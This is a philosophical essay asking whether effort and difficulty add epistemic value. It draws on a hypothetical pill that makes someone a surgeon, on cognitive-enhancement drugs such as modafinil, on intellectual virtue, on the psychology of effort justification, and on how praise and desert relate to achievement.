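Even if Sosa and Tiehen are right that people gain something of epistemic value by reaching truths themselves, doing so needn't be hard. A chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover it, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares?

Suppose a woman and a man who have never met each try to work out whether dominoes can exactly cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. The woman sees immediately that they can't. Opposite corners are the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, but each domino must cover one of each. The man finds the same argument after three weeks of failed attempts. Neither had any help, so they are equally responsible for finding the proof. The man may also have learned which approaches fail, but that extra knowledge doesn't make him more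 responsible for the proof. If his three weeks have some further value, it must be because difficulty is valuable in itself, as Bradford argues.

Tiehen's account allows for even easier contributions. He says in a note that someone who knows a red triangle is there because she sees it can count as thinking for herself. But a layperson who spends a weekend decoding a badly written manual works hard and does almost nothing to establish that its claims are true.

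The agency claim therefore gives a medical student some reason to work out a diagnosis before she looks it up, but no reason for her teachers to make the diagnosis harder to reach. If she recognises an underactive thyroid as soon as she sees the blood test, the conclusion is as much her own as if she had struggled for an hour.

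## Whether difficulty itself adds value

Suppose a woman with no medical training takes a pill and wakes up with everything a good surgeon gains from training. She understands anatomy, has a surgeon's manual skill, and judges as well as any surgeon when to operate and when to wait. A colleague reached the same point after ten hard years. What does the woman who took the pill lack?

A physician who woke up already trained would have no memories of learning her work, but that wouldn't make her worse at understanding or judging anything in medicine. To test whether difficulty matters, we need someone who did the work and found it easy, such as a gifted surgeon who trained for ten years. If difficulty adds epistemic value, a colleague who trained just as long but struggled is better off as a knower than he is.

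In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine more powerful than the pill, which turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. He thought people would be reluctant to use it, and that someone who used it without limit would have no challenges left. The woman who took the pill is only as good as a good surgeon, so an operation that no surgeon has managed before can still challenge her.

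### Soufflés and summits

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, lists running a marathon, winning at chess, baking a perfect soufflé and cultivating a bonsai tree among impressive achievements, and asks why achievement is worth the effort. On her account, an achievement has to meet two conditions:

1. It is difficult, which for her means that it takes enough intense effort.
2. The person causes the result competently, which requires enough justified true beliefs about how her actions bring it about.

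The woman who took the pill may meet the second condition, since she knew what the pill would do. But swallowing it took no effort, so becoming a surgeon wasn't an achievement. This matters to Bradford because difficult tasks exercise the will, and she thinks exercising the will is good in itself.

In one of her arguments, which Carter and Pritchard quote in *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, she points out that there is nothing especially valuable about being on a summit if you got there by helicopter. The climber and the passenger reach the same place, so the difficulty of the climb seems to give the climber's success its value.

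Climbing a mountain plausibly has value that reaching the summit by helicopter lacks, but surgical understanding would be valuable even if it were acquired without effort. The mountain example also doesn't show that the added value comes from difficulty. An expert who climbs without strain has also done something the helicopter passenger hasn't, because she reached the summit by her own skill.

The violinist Heifetz played Paganini effortlessly, which raises the same problem. If difficulty is effort, his performance wasn't an achievement unless his years of practice count as part of it. Hirji, in *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019), objects that this account focuses too narrowly on the will, and proposes that an achievement can fully exercise any of a range of human capacities. Von Kriegstein keeps difficulty but measures it by how likely an adult of average ability would be to fail. On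 either view, Heifetz's performance is an achievement, and so is the first operation the woman performs after taking the pill.

Some difficulty also seems to have no value. Suppose a student has to learn the arteries of the neck while she has toothache, so concentrating takes far more effort than usual. Bradford accepts that effort always has some value but says that other things, such as pleasure and knowledge, can outweigh it. But it is hard to believe that the student gives up even a little value by taking a painkiller. Bradford could say that we have reason to avoid some sources of difficulty, such as pain. But the extra effort seems just as worthless when it comes from noisy building work next door or a badly written textbook.

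That leaves difficulty that comes from the subject itself. The arteries of the neck are hard to learn because there are many of them and they branch in complicated ways. But then the value may come from grasping something complicated, which the gifted surgeon and the woman who took the pill have both done.

Even if Bradford is right about the will, her argument doesn't show that difficulty has epistemic value. Baking a soufflé exercises the will as much as learning anatomy does, but that effort doesn't seem to make the baker a better knower.

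### Understanding as an achievement

*On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, by Carter and Gordon, describes Pritchard's distinction between weak and strong cognitive achievements. A weak achievement is any success in thinking that is due to the thinker's own ability, such as seeing that it is dark outside by looking out of the window. A strong one must also involve overcoming a significant obstacle or exercising significant ability. Pritchard thinks weak achievements can be too trivial to be valuable for their own sake. He argues that understanding why something is so is always a strong achievement, because people either struggle to work it out or have enough ability to do so easily.

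On Pritchard's view, a success is a strong achievement if it involves either overcoming a significant obstacle or exercising great ability. A surgeon who sees at a glance why a patient is bleeding exercises great ability, so her success is a strong achievement even if she found it easy. Pritchard's view therefore doesn't rank a surgeon who struggled above a gifted one.

It doesn't obviously count against the woman who took the pill either. Carter and Pritchard describe Lestrade, whose reasoning has been improved by genetic enhancement. The police give him ten facts about a murder and three suspects, and he quickly works out who did it, which he couldn't easily have done before. Carter and Pritchard say he understands why this suspect must be the murderer, and count such understanding as a cognitive achievement. By the same reasoning, the woman's first diagnosis would also be a cognitive achievement.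 The understanding she woke up with is a harder case, because she didn't use any ability to get it. If it is real understanding, understanding isn't always an achievement.

Carter and Gordon reach a similar conclusion with more ordinary examples. Lauren wonders why her tumble-dryer has stopped and finds it unplugged. She now understands why, but she overcame no significant obstacle and needed no special ability. Forrest, a fire officer with a few weeks' experience and no great intelligence, notices faulty wiring in a burnt house. He understands why the house burnt down because his course covered faulty wiring in the first few days, but he could say little more about it.

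A leading scientist who has studied the wiring and chemistry of the same fire has a clearly more valuable understanding of it than Forrest does, and hers took much more skill or effort to acquire. Carter and Gordon think it is more valuable because she understands a wide subject. She can answer many more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and can easily see where a new piece of information belongs. They accept that achievements are valuable for their own sake and that the most valuable cases of understanding also involve strong achievement, but they don't think the achievement is what makes understanding especially valuable.

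Their account also helps explain why the difficulty claim is appealing. Wide understanding nearly always takes years of hard work, so people rarely see one without the other. The woman who took the pill has the understanding without the work. If Carter and Gordon are right about what makes understanding valuable, hers has all of that value.

### The student on modafinil

Drugs that improve thinking are a milder version of the pill. Some students, for example, take the narcolepsy drug modafinil to stay awake and concentrate. Leon Kass worries that such drugs separate performance from effort and could make achievements trivial. Michael Sandel writes that as an athlete relies more on drugs, our admiration shifts "from the player to his pharmacist". John Harris borrows from Milton's *Paradise Lost* to argue that the ability to stand is worthless without the freedom to fall.

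Gordon and Willis (2023), in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement and the value of achievements*, attribute the same objection to all three, that these drugs reduce the value of what people achieve. But the Harris article they cite is about moral enhancement, where the worry is that people would no longer be free to do wrong. That worry doesn't carry over to taking modafinil before an exam, because the person can still fail.

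Carter and Pritchard compare the objection to a complaint about cheat codes. Nobody cares much about winning a computer game with a code that removes every obstacle. They reply with the case of Moddy, who takes modafinil and solves a maths problem that exhaustion or lack of focus would otherwise have made her give up on. The drug helped her concentrate, but she did the mathematics herself. The problem was still hard, and someone without her skill would have made little progress with the same drug. Carter and Pritchard add that people who find such problems easier will probably move on to harder ones.

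In Gordon and Willis's more impressive version of the example, Moddy has spent over a decade on Fermat's Last Theorem and would have fallen just short of a proof without the drug. They agree that her proof could still be a strong achievement. But they report that the philosopher Wang finds this reply inadequate, because ready access to such drugs will often remove the kind of difficulty that makes achievements valuable. Wang's own defence is that people can show good intellectual character in how they use a drug, and that responsible use can gradually make the drug part of their agency.

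Neither defence satisfies Gordon and Willis. Moddy's case shows that a drug doesn't always make an achievement less valuable, but drugs might still usually do so. Wang's condition is hard to meet because making something part of one's agency seems to require either understanding why it is reliable or having a continuing two-way interaction with it. A memory aid might sometimes allow such an interaction, but a drug is less likely to.

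Their own answer is that drugs can make people more ambitious. They measure the ambition of an achievement by four things:

1. how much skill it demands, relative to the person's own
2. how much effort it demands
3. how many obstacles she has to overcome
4. how far it goes beyond what she has done before in these respects

By the last measure, a novice who climbs a medium-sized mountain may be doing something more ambitious than an expert who climbs Everest. Gordon and Willis concede that Moddy's proof may be less valuable than the same proof produced without modafinil. But she would not have produced it without the drug, and they cite research suggesting that success gives people the confidence to set harder goals. So the drug may lead to more valuable achievements later.

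This is a reasonable argument for letting Moddy have her modafinil, though it relies on a prediction that could be wrong, since she might instead lose confidence in what she can do without the drug. The argument also can't settle whether difficulty adds value, because it assumes that achievements are better when they demand more effort and involve more obstacles.

Running shoes, good tutors and natural talent make things easier, as drugs do, but few people think they make success hollow. If a clear textbook halves the work of learning anatomy, its readers don't understand anatomy any less. Critics of drugs therefore need to explain why making something easier is worse when a drug does it. They can say that a person given a drug without her knowledge doesn't know how she succeeded, but that doesn't apply to Moddy, who knew what she was taking.

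The surgeon's pill goes further than modafinil, because it leaves no learning to do. Kass and Sandel could fairly say that the woman who took it deserves little credit for becoming a surgeon. Her work in the operating room is different, because she has to find the bleeding, decide what to do about it and keep her hands steady, using abilities she now has. She didn't create those abilities, just as the gifted surgeon didn't create his talent.

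### Whether a pill could supply character

Ten years of hard work may also build character. In *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard (2018) argues that schools should build character even if people had an implant that feels like memory. The implant could take over much of what schools now teach, but not intellectual virtues such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness.

Pritchard illustrates this with Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson. Watson has good eyesight and sees that a window is open and a revolver is on the mantelpiece. Holmes, looking at the same room, also sees that someone has faked the murder scene, because he wants to find the truth, actively looks for evidence, and knows which details to ignore. Technology could improve Watson's eyesight enormously without making him observant in this sense. In Pritchard's view, the virtues govern how a person uses their other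 abilities, so technology can only be a tool that a virtuous person uses.

Technology can still help people develop virtues. Pritchard describes a project in which prisoners followed a philosophy course designed for the internet and took part in group discussions. Over a couple of months, they became better at following each other's reasoning and stuck with difficult problems for longer.

Turner (2022), in *Neuromedia, Cognitive Offloading, and Intellectual Perseverance*, worries that the same kind of implant would weaken people's character. The argument is as follows:

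1. Developing and keeping intellectual virtues takes sustained mental activity.
2. People who hand over too many mental tasks can become mentally lazy or passive.
3. So handing over too much can stop people from developing or keeping these virtues.

Turner applies this to perseverance, the disposition to overcome obstacles in pursuit of intellectual goals. In Turner's example, John's mind wanders whenever a task becomes hard. An implant monitors his brain, finds the sources for his essay and writes an outline. He now works more efficiently, but he hasn't become better at overcoming obstacles, because the implant has removed them. Turner thinks intellectual virtues are valuable for their own sake, so this is a loss even if the implant gets John to his goals more reliably than perseverance would. But Turner allows that John could hand over only the dull work and persevere with something he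 cares about more.

These arguments apply well to a device that keeps doing a person's work for her, but the pill changes the woman who takes it and then has no further part in what she does. If it also made her curious, careful and stubborn, her own character would keep her going when an operation went badly at three in the morning.

Turner would deny that the pill had given her virtues. On the view Turner adopts, virtues are by definition traits that people acquire through their own repeated actions and are partly responsible for having, so no technology can directly produce them. Pritchard similarly says that people must acquire virtues reflectively, for example by emulating someone who has them.

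But this settles the matter by definition, much as Zagzebski does when she counts the source of a belief as part of knowing. Turner mentions Heather Battaly's view that an intellectual virtue must be a character trait but its owner need not be responsible for having it. If the pill could produce such traits, it could produce virtues on Battaly's view. Turner and Battaly could agree about everything the woman would notice, care about and do, and disagree only about whether her traits count as virtues given her past.

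She might still need difficulty to keep these traits. Pritchard says people lose intellectual virtues if they don't cultivate them, so a surgeon who met only easy cases from now on might slowly become careless. That would be just as true of the colleague who trained for ten years.

### Why hard-won things seem better

Many people will still feel that the surgeon who struggled has something better, though psychologists have found that this feeling can arise whether or not it is accurate.

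In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited female students to join a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Others had a milder test or none. They all then listened to what they thought was the group's discussion, but was a recording the researchers had made as dull as they could. The women who had taken the severe test rated the discussion more highly than the others did. Psychologists call this effort justification, and usually explain it as people persuading themselves that something was worthwhile because they dislike having suffered for something worthless. The test was more embarrassing than laborious, but later studies found similar results with effort.

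Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, review many such findings alongside evidence that people and animals usually avoid effort if they can get the same reward without it. They write the expected value of making an effort as

Σ [P(outcome | effort) × V(outcome)] + V(effort)

where P is the probability of each outcome, V is its value to the person, and the sum covers all the possible outcomes. Most models treat V(effort) purely as a cost. Inzlicht and colleagues suggest two ways in which effort could add value. It could be rewarding in itself, which would raise V(effort) whether or not the person succeeded. Or it could make the outcome matter more, so that V(outcome) becomes

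V(outcome) × (1 + *w* × effort)

where *w* is how much weight the person gives to effort. If *w* × effort is 0.5, solving a problem that would have been worth 10 to her is worth 15, and a failure that would have been worth −10 is worth −15.

Bradford claims that exercising the will is good in itself. This is closer to the idea that effort is rewarding in itself than to the idea that effort makes people value its products more. There is some evidence that people find effort itself rewarding; for example, some people consistently enjoy hard thinking and seek it out. But Inzlicht and colleagues find more evidence that effort makes people value its products more.

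Self-persuasion can't be the whole explanation, because rats, starlings and even locusts also value food more when they have worked for it. Food may seem better by contrast when an animal is tired and hungry. Another possibility is that people and animals learn to associate effort with rewards because it usually brings them. Rats rewarded for pressing a lever hard, for example, later persisted longer at an unrelated task. People may similarly learn that hard-won understanding tends to be better, and then carry that feeling over to the pill, where the usual reason for it is missing.

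A psychological explanation of why people value difficulty doesn't prove that difficulty has no value. Evolution probably explains why parents love their children, and it doesn't follow that children aren't worth loving. But if people would feel that hard-won understanding is better whether or not it is, their feeling gives us little reason to believe that it is.

The feeling that effort is pointless deserves the same caution. Inzlicht and colleagues report that people are often willing to give more to charity when raising the money takes effort, but are less likely to take part in a demanding fundraiser if an obvious effortless one supports the same cause. If the surgeon's pill went on sale, people who now admire ten years of training might start to see it as pointless, but that wouldn't show that the training had never had any value of its own.

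### Admiration, desert and meaning

People may also feel that the surgeon who struggled is better off because they admire her, which is different from thinking that she knows more. *Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement* (Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt, 2019) distinguishes the praise a person deserves from the value of what she produces. In the paper's example, Jacek and Maurice both hate training and both run a marathon in two hours and 58 minutes, but Maurice takes a drug that makes training less burdensome.

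Maslen and colleagues argue that the praise Maurice and Jacek each deserve depends on whether they pursued the goal voluntarily, how committed they were, what they sacrificed for it and how valuable it was. Effort is only one kind of sacrifice. If the drug lets Maurice train for longer, he may give up more time than Jacek and deserve as much praise.

On this account, the surgeon who struggled probably deserves the most praise, but the gifted surgeon also deserves a good deal, since he gave up ten years. The woman who took the pill deserves little for becoming a surgeon, unless she sold her house to buy the pill so that she could treat people who had no doctor. These differences in praise can be large even if all three see the same tumour on the same scan and understand equally well what it will do.

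Choosing a harder route can even reduce the praise someone deserves. Maslen and colleagues imagine a researcher who could use a new tool to help find a treatment for a deadly virus, but does all the calculations by hand. He risks failing, and so risks hundreds of lives. They think he would deserve some praise if he succeeded, but less than if he had used the tool.

A defender of difficulty could reply that epistemic value depends on history, as the value of Princess Diana's dress does. The pill case doesn't rule this out. But the defender would have to explain why a history of struggle makes someone better off as a knower, and not just more admirable or deserving. Bradford's appeal to the will doesn't explain this, and Pritchard's account treats great skill as an alternative to struggle.

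Difficulty may also make a life more meaningful. The surgeon who struggled can look back on the nights when she nearly gave up and on the first operation that went well, and these may matter more to her than anything she learned. Someone who wants a life like that has a good reason to refuse the pill, just as a pilgrim has a reason to walk to Rome when she could fly, even if she doesn't expect walking to teach her more about Rome.
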